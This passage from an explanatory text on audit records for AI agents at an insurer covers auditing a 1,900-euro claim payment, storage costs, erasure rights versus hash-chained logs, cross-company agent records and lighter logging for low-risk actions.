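| Power to refuse | The clerk could send back only the whole batch |
| Confirmed effect | 11:33: payment system sent 1,900 euros; bank's confirmation attached |
| Links | Earlier: publication of version 4. Later: the customer's complaint of 10 October |
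| Seal | Hash chain; the day's last hash lodged with the audit firm that night |

In this version of the example, the software looks up the rule in force, but nobody has programmed it to compare the two versions of the rule. As a result, it records the mistake accurately and lets the payment through. The complaint goes in a separate, later record that refers to the original, because changing the original in October would break its seal.

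An auditor could now work through these questions:

1. Did the insurer pay? Yes. The bank confirmed a transfer of 1,900 euros.
2. Was the payment within the rules? No, it was 400 euros above the limit in force.
3. Did the agent exceed its authority? No. It was allowed to propose this amount, and it didn't make the payment.
4. Did the clerk exceed theirs? Yes, though not because of the 2,500-euro limit. The clerk could approve only payments within the current guideline.
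5. Could the clerk have known? Not from the screen. At an average of four seconds per proposal, there was no time to look anywhere else, and the clerk couldn't hold back a single payment.
6. Are other customers affected? The links lead from version 3 to the 52 payments that relied on it after its withdrawal, including the nine above the new limit.
7. Has anybody changed the record since? The hashes match the one the audit firm received on 3 March.

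The auditor still can't tell whether the agent arrived at 1,900 euros because of the guideline or the invoice, but can conclude that the payment broke the rules and that the clerk had no fair chance to notice.

The record also doesn't show whether 1,900 euros was a reasonable price for the damage. Tallam acknowledges this as a limit of the whole architecture, since an agent can stay within its authority and still make poor proposals. To judge the price, the auditor would need photographs of the roof and someone who knows roofing costs.

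### What would it cost to store?

Suppose the insurer runs its agents 50,000 times a day and each record takes up 200 kilobytes:

50,000 × 200 kB = 10 GB a day

10 GB × 365 = 3,650 GB, or 3.65 TB, a year

At an assumed price of 0.02 euros per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of records would cost 73 euros a month, or 219 euros for three copies. Human review would cost the insurer far more, at 4,000 euros a day if people checked 1% of the runs at 8 euros each.

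The size of a record depends heavily on how the insurer stores the prompts. The five prompts in the claims run total 18,900 tokens, or about 76 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Most of this is repetition, since each prompt contains the previous one, and the last prompt is only about 23 kilobytes. Longer runs repeat far more text. If an agent makes 200 model calls and each prompt is 1,000 tokens longer than the last, the prompts total 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes. Storing only the new text would take 0.8 megabytes. The insurer can also keep one copy of each guideline, instead of 50,000 copies a day, and put its identifier and hash in the records.

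Srikumar and Nguyen are more pessimistic. They argue that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, keeping and processing the data would become impractically expensive, but they don't give a figure. Their argument is more convincing for live monitoring, where software has to read everything as it arrives, than for an archive that people search a few times a month. An insurer that sends its full records to an observability tool may pay for fast searches it doesn't need.

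### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

A full record of 50,000 runs a day is also a large new collection of personal data. Customers in the European Union can ask a company to erase their data, but a tamper-evident log is supposed to reveal any deletion. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The insurer can probably keep the record of a payment for as long as somebody might dispute it, but would find it harder to justify keeping every question a customer asked about opening hours.

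A common partial answer is to keep the text in an ordinary store and put only its hash in the log. When the insurer must delete the customer's data, it deletes the text but leaves the hash, so the chain still passes its checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends keeping the structure of each record for the full legal period, and keeping the text only if the software blocked the action or sent it for review, or if the output had consequences. An output has consequences when somebody stores it outside the session, sends it to a person or system that didn't ask for it, or relies on it. The proposal to pay 1,900 euros meets this test as soon as the clerk approves it.

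Hashing alone may not hide the data, however. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds and find the match. To prevent this, the insurer can add a long random value to the text before hashing it and store that value with the text. Once the insurer deletes both, nobody can check a guess against the hash.

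Deleted text may also survive in backups. The insurer can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the data has to be deleted, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. This works only if nobody has copied the key. The insurer must also keep the records out of its training data because, according to the book, erasing somebody's data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

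Even the structured fields in a log can identify a person. The entry "Claim 20718, storm damage, 1,900 euros, 3 March" contains no name, but a neighbour could guess whose claim it was. The insurer could replace the claim number with a random identifier and keep a separate, deletable list that links the two. It would also need to limit who can read the log and record who does.

All these methods have drawbacks. Once the text is gone, an auditor can confirm that the agent had some document in its prompt but can't read it. Tallam points out that if the insurer deletes whole records, it must either keep enough proofs for an auditor to verify the rest of the chain or accept that nobody can verify records from before a certain date.

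### Agents that work across companies

Suppose the claims agent sends photographs of the roof to a loss adjusting firm's agent, which replies that the damage is 1,900 euros. The insurer's record contains the question and the answer. The adjusters have the record of how their agent reached the figure, and they may regard it as a trade secret or have deleted it.

Companies increasingly connect agents through two shared protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) for other agents. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, neither can prove that an agent has the abilities it declares. They also do not pass on the limits of the authority behind a request or the purposes to which the customer has consented. The claims manager's 5,000-euro limit would not pass from one company to the other unless they agreed on a way to attach it to each message.

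Tallam's linking identifiers would help a little here. The insurer's auditor could see that a record should exist at the adjusters' firm and ask for it by number. The design also distinguishes a missing record from a record that nothing happened, so the auditor wouldn't take a missing record to mean that the adjusters did nothing. But Tallam leaves open how two companies with different retention rules could keep a joint record that outsiders can verify.

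For now, the insurer would have to rely on receipts and a contract. Each agent could sign a receipt containing the hash of the message it received, and both companies could store it. If the adjusters later claimed that they had said 1,200 euros, the receipt would show whether they had. The contract would specify how long each side keeps its records, who may ask for them and how quickly the other side must respond. Although a company wouldn't have a contract with an intruder, such terms might have spared OpenAI and Hugging Face some of the days they spent matching evidence.

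Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format that covers the model, the tools and the data an agent used, with rules on access and retention built in from the start. They expect this to take time. Even with a common format, the adjusters could refuse to hand over the contents.

### A lighter record for low-risk actions

The insurer doesn't need all of this when an agent sorts incoming claims into queues, because if a claim ends up in the wrong queue, somebody moves it. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies currently decide how much to monitor based on their engineering budgets. Risk is a better basis for deciding how much to monitor and how much to record.

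| | Full record | Light record |
|---|---|---|
| Use for | Payments, messages to outsiders, access to sensitive data, anything the software refused or sent to a person | Cheap, reversible actions inside the company |
| Fields | All ten, plus the human review | Requester, agent version, permission, tool call and parameters, effect, links, seal |
| Text of prompts and replies | Keep as long as a dispute can arise | Delete after seven days, except for a random 1% of runs |

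The software should record every run in full at first and reduce the record later. That way it doesn't have to choose what to keep before the agent has done anything important, as a trace sampler does. If a run leads to a payment or a complaint within the seven days, the insurer keeps the full record.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 50,000 daily runs need a full record and that a light record is 2 kilobytes. The full records come to 400 megabytes a day, the light ones to 96, and the random 1% of the other 48,000 runs that are also kept in full to another 96. That makes 592 megabytes a day, or about 216 gigabytes a year, plus 70 gigabytes for the most recent seven days. This saves little money. The greater benefit is that the insurer has far less personal data to protect, because it deletes the text of about 95% of its runs within a week.

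Somebody has to decide which actions are reversible, and the database doesn't always show this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an email that is recalled after someone has read it. It recommends that a governance body classify the actions in a versioned table, so that an auditor can check which classification applied on a given day.

A light record also has to include the amount and the customer, because small actions can add up. An agent that may give a customer 50 euros in credit without approval could do so 30 times and hand out 1,500 euros. Tallam would require approval whenever an agent gives money away, whichever tool it uses and however small the sum. That would create a lot of work for the clerks. The insurer could instead have a program add up each customer's credits and switch to full records once the total passes a threshold. But if the agent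 had spread the credits over 30 weeks, the text behind most of them would already be gone.
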